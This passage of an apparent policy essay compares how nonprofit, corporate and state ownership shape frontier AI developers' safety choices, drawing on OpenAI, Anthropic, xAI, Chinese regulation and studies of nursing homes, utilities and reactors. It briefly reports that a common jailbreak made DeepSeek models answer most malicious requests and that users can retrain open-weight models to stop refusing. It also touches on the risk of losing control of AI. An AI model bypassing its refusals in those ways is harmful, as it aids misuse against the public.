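Safety was still part of the background. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who removed Altman, testified to growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Fortune (2026), the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late.

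The crisis is good evidence that a board will struggle to remove a popular chief executive if the staff and the main supplier of computing power object. It is much weaker evidence that staff will defeat a board that asks for caution. The directors weren't blocking a model or ordering more tests, so employees did not have to choose between a safer release and a richer company. In their letter, the employees attacked the board's competence and denied that OpenAI was moving too fast. They might have accepted a two-month delay from directors who explained why they wanted it.

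Honesty towards the board matters for safety, because directors can't judge a release if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about it. Later events are more directly relevant, though. Rosie Campbell, a former employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that OpenAI broke up two teams working on long-term risks, including her own. She also worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced.

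### The conversion plan and its partial reversal

In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to move control of its business from the charity to the for-profit company. It argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of building the systems it wanted. According to Weiss, critics including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the charity in control, and an October 2025 deal made that binding but removed the profit caps. Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants.

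OpenAI's history gives pessimists some support, because the need for money led it from having no investors in 2015 to having investors with capped returns in 2019 and uncapped returns in 2025. But charitable control survived because OpenAI had begun as a charity. The attorneys general would have had no comparable say over an ordinary company's reorganisation. OpenAI's original form therefore mattered, although outside officials had to enforce charitable control.

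The charity may not use the control it kept. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the campaign against the plan, sees early signs that the charity is not overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended, and says it may lack the staff and access to do so. One critic also told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the deal if the structure made it hard to sell the company's shares at a good price.

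### DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

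The failed talks suggest that a parent company won't readily give up control of a valuable laboratory. Unlike OpenAI's critics, DeepMind's managers had no attorney general to appeal to. But we can learn little about safety from the case, because nobody knows whether an independent DeepMind would have been more careful. It would still have needed to buy computing power, quite possibly from Google.

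In August 2025, while Musk was fighting OpenAI over its change of structure, CNBC reported that xAI had dropped its own public benefit status (cited in Future of Life Institute, 2026). Gizmodo explained that Nevada law had let shareholders enforce xAI's public benefit through a special court proceeding. But people who had invested in a company run by Musk were unlikely to sue him for putting profit ahead of that benefit.

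xAI is a clear example of a benefit status with no independent body to defend it. It is a poor example of amoral drift, since Musk was in charge before and after the change. No investor or employee is known to have forced it on him.

### Whether money always wins

Lévesque's study compares the legal form of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. Lévesque argues that all three began from the belief that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but that the need to keep raising money leads them to resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". In *Coming Soon*, a summary published ahead of the study, Lévesque (2026) adds that selling shares to the public will weaken the mission further.

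Military work fits this conclusion well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Documents obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Developers reached the same decision under a trust, a charity, an ordinary public company and a founder with nearly complete control. Money may not be the whole explanation, because some executives sincerely believe that democracies need AI for their defence.

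OpenAI and Anthropic also behaved alike in June 2026. Within two weeks, both called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

Other decisions are harder to reconcile with Lévesque's conclusion. Anthropic said it had resisted letting the military use its models for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* A company that cared only about money would probably have avoided that dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic also decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Its decision to delay training in 2026 may be another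 exception.

Each example can be read less favorably. Anthropic later sought a compromise with the government, and a reputation for principle may attract customers and engineers. The AI Now Institute, which published Lévesque's study, quotes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that Anthropic omitted details outsiders would need to verify its claims about Mythos. But if every costly decision counts as marketing, no evidence could count against the claim that money always wins. Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and weapons is a real counterexample to that claim, because it brought an immediate penalty and an uncertain reward.

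Anthropic's refusal in its standoff with the Pentagon doesn't clearly show that ownership made the difference. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that a developer's structure may shape how it balances profit, safety and national security, and that OpenAI's restructuring gave it more freedom to pursue profit. Yet OpenAI also amended its military contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. There is no public sign that Anthropic's trustees had to overrule its executives, who may simply have wanted to refuse. The record better supports a more modest version of Lévesque's claim, that developers usually give way when a great deal of money is at stake and that the exceptions don't clearly come from their legal structures.

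### Why an ordinary company might be careful

Optimists reply that companies can have financial reasons to be cautious. A company that sells a dangerous product may have to compensate its victims, and may lose customers and the trust of its staff. If its shares are publicly traded, it must tell investors about serious risks. Weiss explains that courts allow directors to be this cautious if it could plausibly pay in the long run.

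A company with a large business has more to lose from an accident. Suppose that skipping some tests would save $50 million and create a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A start-up worth $2 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $20 million and it skips the tests. A company worth $500 billion would have to pay for all the damage, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it runs the tests. On this argument, Alphabet has a stronger financial reason to be careful than a small developer with a good charter.

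The argument fails for the worst disasters. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage and skipping the tests created a one in 100,000 chance of it, the expected damage would be $100 million, twice the saving. But the large company could still lose only $500 billion, so its own expected loss would be $5 million, and it would skip the tests too. It would have even less to fear if victims couldn't prove which model had harmed them. Liability therefore works best for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for.

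Disclosure has a similar limit. Public companies must publish more than private ones, and Lévesque, though pessimistic overall, thinks securities law and shareholder campaigns will give critics new ways to hold developers to their promises. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, came under these rules in 2026. But securities law exists to protect investors, so it requires a company to disclose that it could harm other people mainly when that harm could also hurt its share price.

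Investors also punish companies for falling behind. The Harvard chapter notes that Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value over fears that it was losing the AI race, and that Microsoft's shares fell when OpenAI dismissed Altman. An executive who watches the share price will see the loss from a delay at once but may never see one from a rare accident.

Toner and McCauley, who had sat on a board designed to resist profit pressure, concluded that neither good intentions nor company structure was enough. In a 2024 article quoted by TIME, they wrote that self-regulation would be unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives" and that governments must play an active role.

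## The case for state direction, and its record

Toner and McCauley wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Supporters of state direction go further and want a government to own frontier development or make its main decisions.

A government doesn't need a return on its money, so it can pay for tests that no customer would pay for, and it can shelve a finished model without going bankrupt. It can stop every developer in its territory, whereas OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees can restrain only their own company. Voters in a democracy can remove the officials in charge, but they have no say over who sits on Anthropic's Trust. A state can also move the work into guarded buildings with vetted staff, where spies would have a harder time stealing a model.

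A government that ran both Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, would care about their combined result, which is 100 if both are careful, 80 if one hurries and 60 if both hurry. It would therefore make both careful, even if it ignored harm to the public.

The argument weakens if Alder and Birch belong to rival governments. A company that loses the race misses a prize, but a government may also fear that the winner will dominate it. Suppose each government values winning at 100 and losing at minus 100, and an accident leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each can expect 0. A government that hurries against a careful rival has an 80% chance of avoiding an accident and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning, so it can expect 64. Hurrying therefore gains it 64, compared with 22 for a company. Care is the better choice only if the government counts the public's losses from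 an accident at more than 320, compared with 110 for a company. Governments probably count more of the harm, since the victims are their citizens, but they may also have more reason to race.

### Proposals for a national project

The best-known American proposals would keep private companies involved. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. The government would pay leading AI and data centre companies through long-term contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something similar in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the core researchers to move to a secure site and thought the companies might form a joint venture with the government, much as Lockheed Martin works for the military.

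Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a form of state direction in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. They base it on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, although Amodei had argued for a coalition of democracies to keep the lead, not for public ownership.

Others do want public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". In June 2026, US officials were considering a more limited form of ownership, in which the government would take a stake in AI companies, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026). Some Republicans liked the idea, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused them of hypocrisy.

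A government stake in an AI developer could undermine the case for state direction, because the government, like the OpenAI Foundation, would then have a financial reason to want a risky release. Full ownership has the same problem if a finance ministry comes to rely on the profits.

### Objections

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. They think that under a national project, one authority could impose safeguards and fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. So they rate the risk of misuse as low with such a project and high if governments continue to regulate lightly. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and think a project would raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgements,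 and no national project exists to test them against.

Their worry about war comes from the race between countries. A guarded site protects secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. A foreign government that can't see how far a project has got may assume the worst and speed up its own. The more secure a project is, the weaker the argument from democratic accountability, because voters can't judge what they don't know about.

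Military and intelligence agencies have much of the experience in running secret sites, and they would probably want the models for their own work. The government would also have to inspect itself. An official who found a fault in the project might have to report it to the minister who promised the president quick results. Studies of public utilities give some evidence on how governments treat their own violations.

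The last objection is that a successful project could give one government enormous power over its opponents and its own citizens. Adam Thierer opposes both government control and government ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that people have called for central control of every major new technology. That history is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

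### Degrees of state direction

A government can direct a developer without owning it. The steps below run roughly from least to most control:

| What the government does | Example |
|---|---|
| Sets rules for every developer | China's 2023 rules on generative AI |
| Sets terms as a customer | The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude |
| Decides who may use a model | US limits on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
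| Owns shares and picks a director | A Chinese state-backed fund's 1% stake in part of ByteDance |
| Builds its own models | No frontier model by December 2026 |

Every government regulates companies to some extent, so calling every regulated company state-directed would make little sense. The term fits better when officials can change a company's decision about a particular model. By that test, both China and the United States directed private developers in 2026.

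### How China steers its developers

Private founders and shareholders own most of China's leading developers, but officials have several ways to influence them, including registration. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Its models must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. These rules encourage caution about what a chatbot tells people, but they don't apply to models that aren't offered to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

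The state also has money and people inside the companies. In March 2025, investors including funds backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan, about $137 million, into Z.ai. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and picked one of its directors. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, including private companies. Outsiders can rarely tell whether these party organisations influence decisions about AI models or mostly hold meetings.

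Since the start of 2026, China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. After Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, Chinese officials worried about losing technology and talent and made Meta undo the purchase. The travel restrictions on their families give executives a strong reason to listen to officials, regardless of who owns the company.

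In July 2026, Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had added to the authorities' concerns about protecting Chinese technology. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it over the internet. Days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

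These controls could make AI safer by accident. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, so nobody can take them back. A state that reviews each open release could stop a dangerous one. But China designed the controls to keep valuable technology from rivals, so officials might worry more about a safe model with commercial value than a dangerous one that is easy to replace.

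### Chinese developers' safety conduct

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. The American models used for comparison answered 8%. A gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone, even though CAISI belongs to a rival government. DeepSeek had by then worked under China's content rules for about two years, and they had evidently not made its models resistant to misuse.

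In October 2026, Moonshot, another private Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model as a precaution, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the previous one.

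The method suits models with public weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November. A user who downloads a model can often train it to stop refusing requests, but teaching it knowledge it never learned is harder, though someone with enough skill and data could still do it. There is no public sign that officials ordered the change, so it is stronger evidence that a private company will accept some loss of capability than it is that state direction makes developers careful.

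In September 2026, China's internet regulator was also checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. That would give a foreign company Chinese users' data. The inquiry shows that the regulator will investigate leading developers, but it is weak evidence of how the regulator would treat a model that might help someone build a weapon.

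### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person involved. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

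In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each limit. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so "lawful use" would permit a great deal of surveillance. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

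The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a supplier having a veto over the armed forces. That objection has some force, because Americans elect the president, who commands the military, but don't elect Amodei. But the Pentagon was asking the public to trust its intentions instead of putting the limits in writing, as Anthropic wanted.

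On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

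Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August, the California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work.

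In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law. The two judges in the majority held that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour when it trained new versions, and that its good intentions made no legal difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department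 of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

In this dispute, the state pushed for less caution, and competition between developers helped it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Bloomberg Government suggests that OpenAI's structure made this easier, because it can present a military contract as income for its Foundation's charitable work. Anthropic has no such charity. Even if Anthropic's structure helped it refuse, the Pentagon could still buy AI elsewhere, whereas a legal limit on surveillance would have bound the Pentagon whichever company it chose.

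### The restrictions of summer 2026

A few months later, the same government was holding models back. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary cybersecurity tests before release, according to Dawn (2026).

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the danger. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

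According to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), the government let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June. By 1 July, it had lifted the controls altogether. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls.

OpenAI had more warning. It showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before their launch on 26 June and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promised a wider release within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company accepted the delay but said such controls should not become permanent, because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

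Both interventions pushed towards caution. They also support the argument that a state can order a halt, since Anthropic shut down two leading models after a single letter, while its own Trust would have had to work through directors. But a quick halt helps only if officials choose the right model and the right people to cut off. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, even if they worked on safety, but let any American use them, however dangerous. The government gave no reasons for the order, so outsiders can't judge whether it prevented any harm.

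The administration had not planned to regulate this way. It publicly opposed a licensing agency for AI, but officials privately admitted that they couldn't leave the industry alone, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. They had to improvise because of fears about hacking.

### Control without ownership

The US government wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI in February and more limits on foreigners' use in June. China wanted to keep its technology and engineers at home. Both governments were trying to keep a powerful technology available to themselves and away from their rivals. That aim can lead to caution, as it did when Washington held back models that could help hackers. But it gives a government much less reason to slow its own military, or to delay a model that might be dangerous but would put it ahead.

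These cases can't show how a state-owned developer would behave. Publicly funded institutes have built models, such as Falcon in the United Arab Emirates and Apertus in Switzerland, but by December 2026 no government had openly built a frontier model. A secret project may exist. The nearest evidence comes from private companies under government pressure, which still had to consider shareholders, customers and rivals.

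The cases weaken one argument for state ownership, since the US government stopped frontier models without owning any part of their developers. They also suggest that a national project could lose the independence that let Anthropic, as a separate company, refuse the Pentagon, publish its reasons and take the government to court. The head of a state laboratory who refused the same demand could resign or speak out, but the government would keep the model and could appoint someone more willing.

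## What ownership comparisons in other industries show

Frontier AI has too few developers for a statistical comparison of owners. Charities, companies and governments run thousands of nursing homes, hospitals, power plants and water utilities. These industries are not racing to build a new technology, but they can be used to test whether nonprofits are more careful, whether public bodies follow safety rules, and how competition affects both.

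### Nursing homes

Contract failure theory predicts that nonprofits should do better where customers can't judge quality, and nursing homes are the usual example. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 had less consistent results.

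In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more staff or better-qualified staff. About 8% fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying too long in one position. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer violations at inspections, but those two differences could be due to chance.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned owners to homes at random, so nonprofit homes may differ in other ways. The results also varied widely between studies for reasons the reviewers couldn't find, and most of the data came from the United States. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) examined all 10,168 German homes and found that for-profit ones did worse in five of six quality categories. They also charged about 10% less,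 so part of the gap may reflect price. A Swedish study, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes.

Nursing homes that change owners offer a better test. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports that homes got worse on some measures after becoming for-profit. But homes that became nonprofit were generally improving both before and after the change, so something besides ownership was affecting their quality. Lévesque's suggestion to compare OpenAI with its earlier self has the same problem, because OpenAI's products, staff and rivals changed along with its structure.

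For-profit owners also differ from one another. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The data include 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

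A simple comparison suggested that private equity buyouts raised deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days by about 2%. But homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide some of the harm. The researchers corrected for this using how far each patient lived from a private equity home, since patients tend to choose a nearby home regardless of how ill they are. With this correction, the increase in deaths was 11%. After buyouts, nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

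The distance method accounts for how patients choose homes, but not fully for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy. Results also varied widely around the average, and some patients did slightly better. Still, all the homes in the study were for-profit, so the result suggests that how strongly an owner wants quick returns can matter even when the legal form stays the same.

### Whether nonprofits resist financial incentives

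A nonprofit that provides better care might still pursue money when offered enough of it. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) tested this on 397 Californian hospitals. In 1990 the state began paying large sums to hospitals where poor patients accounted for at least 25% of costs. A typical hospital just below that threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients.

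The new payments made it profitable to treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not patients without insurance. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals took Medicaid patients from public hospitals to about the same extent, and both left the uninsured behind. If nonprofits cared less about money, they should have responded less than for-profit hospitals did. Public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from 42% to 29% in five years, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%.

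Nonprofit hospitals didn't spend the money more generously than for-profit ones either. Their net worth rose by $85 for every $100 they received, compared with $100 at for-profit hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds mostly added to their financial investments. Public hospitals behaved differently because they couldn't keep the money. For every $100 the state paid them, local governments cut their subsidies by about $100.

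Duggan's hospital findings suggest that nonprofit managers can respond to financial incentives even when they keep none of the money, because they want their organisation to be richer. This strengthens the earlier concern about the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake.

Duggan studied one payment change in one state, and looked more at which patients hospitals treated and how they used the money than at safety. Nonprofit hospitals receive fewer donations than most other charities and get most of their income from charging for services. That makes them a better guide to OpenAI, which also depends on sales, than to charities in general.

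Other hospital studies disagree about how much ownership matters. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz studied more than 30 medical services in urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals specialised in different services depending on profitability. Horwitz thinks their different aims best explain this. But *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) followed Medicare patients with four common conditions and found no difference by ownership in their survival or recovery. Nonprofit hospitals may therefore offer different services from for-profit hospitals without providing the same services more safely.

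### Public bodies and safety rules

Supporters of state direction expect a government to be more careful than a company. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how well public and private facilities obeyed two American environmental laws. It used records from 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The comparison adjusted for factors such as facility size and the income of the surrounding area.

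| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any violation of the air law | About 9% more likely |
| Serious violation of the air law | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Missed water tests or reports | 29% more violations |
| Fine after breaking the air law | About 20% less likely |

The gap in missed tests and reports is the most relevant to AI. A utility's water can be unsafe because its source is poor, but its managers control whether they test the water and publish the results.

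Konisky and Teodoro explain the gaps by who pays. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A fine on a public utility falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the utility down. Public bodies can also get the rules changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam's environmental effects, then got an exemption from Congress.

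The differences are small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely to be breaking the air law than a private one. When the researchers included every type of large polluter, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The differences in penalties other than fines were not significant either. Private companies ran only 480 of the water utilities, and public facilities may serve places that companies avoid. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatisation, which can also reduce accountability.

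By contrast, Ronald and colleagues report that nursing home studies which separate public homes from other nonprofits often find that the public ones give the best care. A government owner may therefore have less reason to cut corners for profit, but an outside regulator will find it harder to make that owner comply.

### When competition rewards care

After the United States opened its electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in several measures of safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which also produced more electricity.

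Hausman (2014) explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so managers who sell electricity at market prices gain by avoiding incidents. Suppose that skipping $5 million of maintenance creates a 20% chance of a 40-day shutdown, and that the reactor earns $1 million a day. The expected loss is $8 million, so an owner selling at market prices would do the maintenance. A utility that could recover half of the lost income from its customers would expect to lose only $4 million, so it would skip the maintenance.

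The sales changed the owners and the price rules together, so the study can't show which of them improved safety. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai repeated the analysis and raised several problems, and Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. No American reactor melted down during the period, so the data cover ordinary incidents and can't show whether the risk of a disaster changed.

Competition had the opposite effect on garages that test car emissions. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price, so they can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase equals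 roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage made the effect slightly larger.

A garage that fails a car can lose the owner's repair work, worth thousands of dollars a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, so they had no customers to lose. These garages did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded most leniently to competition. Garages were lenient even though the state audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year.

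The researchers only inferred cheating from unusually high pass rates. Garages also choose where to open, so busy areas may differ in ways the data don't capture. But Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a similar pattern among carmakers, with more emissions cheating where competition was fiercer.

Because an incident costs a reactor's owner money while leniency earns a garage money, the effect of competition on safety depends on whether carelessness loses or gains business. This effect may also vary among nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that private equity buyouts increased nursing staff where homes faced a lot of competition and reduced it where they faced little.

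### Danish foundations

Several large companies in northern Europe have an owner much like OpenAI's, called an industrial foundation. This is a nonprofit that controls an ordinary business. Its board members choose their own successors, nobody outside the board can remove them, and their pay doesn't depend on the company's profits. In Denmark, such foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), who studied 110 foundation-owned firms.

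These companies show that nonprofit control can last in competitive markets. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, uses Danish data to show that foundations keep their companies longer than other owners do. Foundation-owned companies also replace their managers less often. That could protect a cautious chief executive from impatient investors, but it could also keep a reckless one in the job.

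Foundation ownership may leave a company with less money to grow. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* lists a shortage of capital among its expected drawbacks, along with the lack of a personal profit motive. In Germany, Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned firms financed themselves more cautiously than similar family firms and performed slightly worse financially. Slow growth is a bigger problem for a frontier AI developer, which has to pay for its next model, than for a brewer.

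None of these studies measures safety. The closest is a comparison of firms across 28 countries. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, written by one of the researchers, reports that foundation-owned firms scored about 8 percentage points higher on ratings of their environmental, social and governance practices. Such ratings depend partly on what companies publish about themselves. Founders also tend to leave a company to a foundation once it is successful, so the good results may predate foundation ownership.

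### What carries over to AI

How far each finding applies to AI depends on how closely the industry resembles it:

| Industry | Can outsiders measure the harm? | Does a regulator inspect? | Could one failure be catastrophic? | What can carelessness gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Partly, through deaths, sores and staffing | Yes | No | Lower costs |
| Water utilities | Mostly, against legal limits | Yes | Rarely | Lower costs |
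| Nuclear reactors | Yes for incidents, poorly for the risk of a meltdown | Yes | Yes | Lower costs, at the risk of a shutdown |
| Emissions testing | Only through audits and statistics | Yes | No | A customer's repair work |
| Frontier AI | Partly for misuse, poorly for loss of control | Only in part | Yes | Possibly a lasting lead over every rival |

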